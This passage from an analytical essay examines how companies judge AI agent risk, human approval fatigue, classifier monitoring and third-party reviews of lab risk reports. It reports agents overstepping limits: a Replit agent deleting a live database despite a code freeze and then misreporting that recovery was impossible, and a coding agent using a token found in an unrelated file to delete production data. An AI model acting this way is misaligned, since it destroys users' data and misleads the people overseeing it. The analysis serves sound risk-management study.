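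The same form can also lead a company to refuse a useful agent. Suppose another agent pays suppliers' invoices. The possible saving and worst case are the same, and the engineers put its risk at 1%. They tick "moderate" again. A different executive, who has just read about an agent that deleted a company's database, takes this to mean 10% and keeps the approvals. The company gives up $1.5 million a year on average.

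This mistake does less harm than the other one but is harder to discover, since a refusal never causes an incident that someone has to explain. It may also be common. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use agents built on its models, concludes that users give models less freedom than the models can handle. Anthropic has a financial interest in this conclusion because it earns more when people use agents more, but an executive who last tried an agent a year ago could easily make this mistake.

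### How autonomy grows without a decision

Even a sound decision can go out of date as the agent changes. BCG warns that companies naturally give a successful agent more autonomy or new abilities, and that these upgrades "may not trigger a comprehensive review". Suppose the parts distributor had correctly estimated the risk at 2% and dropped the approvals. Over the next year, an engineer lets the agent negotiate by email, the vendor replaces the model, and a manager raises the maximum order size. If each change adds one percentage point, the risk is now 5% and the company should bring the approvals back, but no single change looked big enough for anyone to revisit the decision.

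A year without a serious failure is weak evidence that the risk is low. If a yearly chance of failure of 1% and one of 10% seemed equally likely at the start, one quiet year lowers the probability that the 10% figure is right only from 50% to 48%, and five quiet years lower it to 38%. People often find a good record more reassuring than it should be, as NASA did during the normalization of deviance before the Challenger accident. The distributor would learn more from small mistakes, such as odd orders that staff had to cancel, because they happen more often.

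Sometimes the vendor increases an agent's autonomy. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company changed the default setting of its coding agent on several plans. Claude Code had asked users to approve individual actions. In new sessions, a classifier (an automated check) would instead review actions and block those that looked dangerous. Customers who had already chosen a setting could keep it, and administrators at large companies would get an email before the change reached them. But a small team that had never chosen a setting got a more autonomous agent and a notice in the product, without having to make a decision.

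Anthropic argues that the change makes the agent safer, because people review permission requests so badly. It has published unusually detailed data on this.

### How well do people review an agent's actions?

In its February 2026 study, Anthropic compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. New users approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages) compared with 5% for new users. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that people's trust was growing as well as the models' abilities.

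Experienced users may stop checking each step and instead watch for trouble, which could be better or worse supervision. The study counted approvals and interruptions but didn't measure harm, so it can't show whether users stepped in before anything went wrong. People who let the agent run freely also have fewer chances to refuse a request, so they must interrupt it to object. Anthropic notes that some users may simply have been changing a default setting they found inconvenient. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been more comfortable with automation from the start.

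In the August data, users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, and 62% had at some point told it to stop asking or switched the requests off. Most of the requested actions were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But they rejected 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they think harder about a few large decisions than about hundreds of small ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this inattention to frequent requests "approval fatigue".

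Anthropic also paid for an experiment in which 1,053 professional testers used the agent in a practice environment. During each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. They tested the classifier on the same commands.

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

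The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier caught 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Combining the two would have barely improved on the classifier alone, because the testers caught only six of the 116 commands it missed.

This is good evidence that routine approval is a weak safeguard, although people may be more careful with their own work than with a practice project. It is weaker evidence for the classifier, since Anthropic was testing its own product. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier involved serious harm that the user hadn't asked for. But these rates cover only flagged sessions, and the people who chose each setting may have been doing different work. Anthropic still advises customers to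 review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The parts distributor's engineers assumed that the buyers would catch nearly every serious failure, but the results cast doubt on that. If the chance of failure without approvals is 10%, the buyers must catch at least 40% of failures to justify their $2 million cost. If they did no better than Anthropic's testers, they would prevent an average of only $680,000 in losses a year. The company should then drop the approvals after all, but it should not keep using the agent as though the buyers had made it safe. Buyers who see 30 orders a day may well do better than programmers who see hundreds of requests. The company could find out by adding a few bad orders to the queue.

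### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building a web application with an AI agent from Replit, a company that hosts software and coding tools. He had told the agent to freeze the code, but it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, as Fortune (2025) reported. The agent then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data.

Lemkin's application and database were both inside Replit's own platform, so he had not given the agent access to an outside system. Replit had designed the platform so that an agent doing development work could change live data. The freeze was only an instruction to the agent. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible". The company then separated development databases from live ones and began work on a setting that lets the agent plan but not change anything.

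In April 2026 PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost its live database and recent backups in nine seconds. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the loss in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. According to bubbles.town, a coding agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when its credentials failed. It found a token, a kind of digital key, in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses. The Verge reported that PocketOS hadn't realized Railway's system would also let the token delete live data without asking for confirmation. PocketOS eventually recovered its data. The Verge also cautioned that part of the story comes from the agent's own account.

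No manager or customer of either company had weighed the risk of a deleted database and accepted it. At PocketOS, the people who issued the key didn't know what it gave access to, so for them the risk was *not observed*, although Railway could have told them. Both cases involve small businesses whose founder or owner was close to the work, so they are better examples of a gap between customer and vendor than of bad news being softened as it moves up a hierarchy.

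### The right conclusion on weak evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is one of the most detailed public records of how an AI laboratory judges its own risks. It covers the company's models as of 15 July, including an unreleased one that staff used heavily. Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models as "low". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company had rated this risk "very low" in February and attributed the change to cyberattacks that its models had carried out during internal tests. Many claims in the *Risk Report* use terms such as "unlikely", "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A director who didn't know which probabilities Anthropic meant by these terms would face the same difficulty as the parts distributor's executive.

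In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. Their main reason was that the models' abilities were still limited, not that Anthropic's safeguards or training were effective. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

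METR's and Anthropic's reasons for considering the risk low matter more to a decision-maker than the fact that they agree. If the risk is low because the models can't yet do enough damage, it will rise as the models improve, even if Anthropic's safeguards stay just as good. A board that heard only that METR agreed with Anthropic would probably accept the risk for too long.

The review was limited. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication, although it removed nothing and the researchers changed no conclusions.

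METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May on an earlier report. It agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, but found that Anthropic hadn't shown this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR was reassured instead by later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model was automating any key field of research. When METR (2026) reviewed the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage its users or developers in March, its confidence also came partly from weeks of use without a major incident. Such evidence is useful, but it comes too late for whoever has to approve the release.

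METR had far more access to Anthropic's data for its November review of another part of the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by July. Anthropic had concluded that AI had not yet doubled the company's pace of progress, though SiliconANGLE notes that Anthropic was less confident of this than before. Crossing a threshold is supposed to make a company reconsider its decision, so the threshold does little good if the company and its reviewers can't tell whether a model has crossed it.

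### Would better-informed leaders accept less risk?

If the parts distributor's executive had known that "moderate" meant 10%, the company would have kept its approvals, because it would have borne the whole $50 million loss. But companies don't always bear the whole loss. If $40 million of it fell on customers and suppliers, the company's break-even probability would be 20%, and an executive who knew the true figure was 10% would still drop the approvals.

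Competition has a similar effect. If keeping the approvals also costs the company $4 million a year in business lost to faster rivals, dropping them is worth $6 million and the break-even on the full $50 million rises to 12%. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 and later moved to outside evaluation, the kind of work METR does. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argues that competition pushes every leading AI company to underinvest in safety because "the cost of falling behind is too high".

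When OpenAI decided to resume testing on 7 July, its response leaders did not know about the message board. More information might have changed that decision, though it might not have changed the minds of the executives who put the test schedule ahead of two employees' warning about monitoring.

Leaders do sometimes make sacrifices when the evidence is bad enough. On 7 August OpenAI said it had paused parts of its Astra model's development after internal evaluations found large advances in coding and hacking, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). Eleven days later it said it would slow the development of its models while it overhauled its research systems, X-Risk Daily also reported. Both announcements came within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, so it's hard to tell how much OpenAI was responding to its evaluations and how much to a public disaster.

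Anthropic's record is also mixed. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a defense by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, who lists safety measures that he says cost it a great deal, such as delaying its Mythos model and strictly filtering questions about biology. His critic Nathan Calvin points out that the company also dropped its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it couldn't show that its models were safe enough. Amodei replies that Anthropic needed the flexibility. Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were real but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced the company to act as it did.

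Better information would lead some leaders to accept more risk, as it would have with the invoice agent. On balance, it should bring the risks that companies run closer to the ones they intend to run. It can't make a company count losses that fall on other people, because that requires liability law and regulation.

### Expiring approvals and limits on autonomy

| Remedy | What it helps with | How it can fail |
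|---|---|---|
| Approvals that expire | Estimates that have gone out of date | Executives renew them without looking |
| A review after each change of model, tools or permissions | Autonomy that grows between renewals | A vendor makes a change without telling the customer |
| More autonomy only after good test results | Trust that rests on a quiet year | Tests rarely show how likely a rare disaster is |
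| Limits that other software enforces | Failures that nobody predicted | The limit is set too high, or blocks useful work |

When an approval expires, someone has to review the evidence again. In its June progress report, METR (2026) similarly called periodic assessments of a whole AI company much more promising than assessments of a single model at its release. Anthropic already publishes its risk reports every three to six months.

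However, renewals can become as routine as permission requests. At an organization with 1,200 agents, about the average in IBM's spring survey, an executive who had to renew every approval each quarter would face 4,800 decisions a year, or about 19 every working day. Companies should reserve signed approvals for agents that can do something expensive or irreversible. They should also reduce those agents' autonomy automatically when an approval lapses, in case the executive is too busy to review it.

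Tying autonomy to test results works well for common mistakes but badly for rare ones. Suppose the distributor's agent places 10,000 orders a year. To keep the annual chance of a serious failure below 4%, the chance per order must stay below about four in a million. After *n* tests without a serious failure, the company can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. It would therefore need about 735,000 realistic test orders without a serious failure. Executives are unlikely to wait for that, so in practice someone will decide that less evidence is enough.

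Limiting the damage is often easier. BCG suggests that companies decide in advance what to keep off limits to agents. A hospital, for example, might let agents talk to patients and staff but not open patient records. Replit's separation of its databases also limits the damage without relying on the agent to follow an instruction.

If the distributor's payment system rejected large orders, and this cut the worst loss from $50 million to $5 million, the break-even would rise from 4% to 40%. Dropping the approvals would then make sense at either the engineers' 10% or the executive's 1%, and it would no longer matter much how anyone read the word "moderate". The executive would still need to know that the payment system enforces the limit. At the appliance seller, that information stayed with the engineer.
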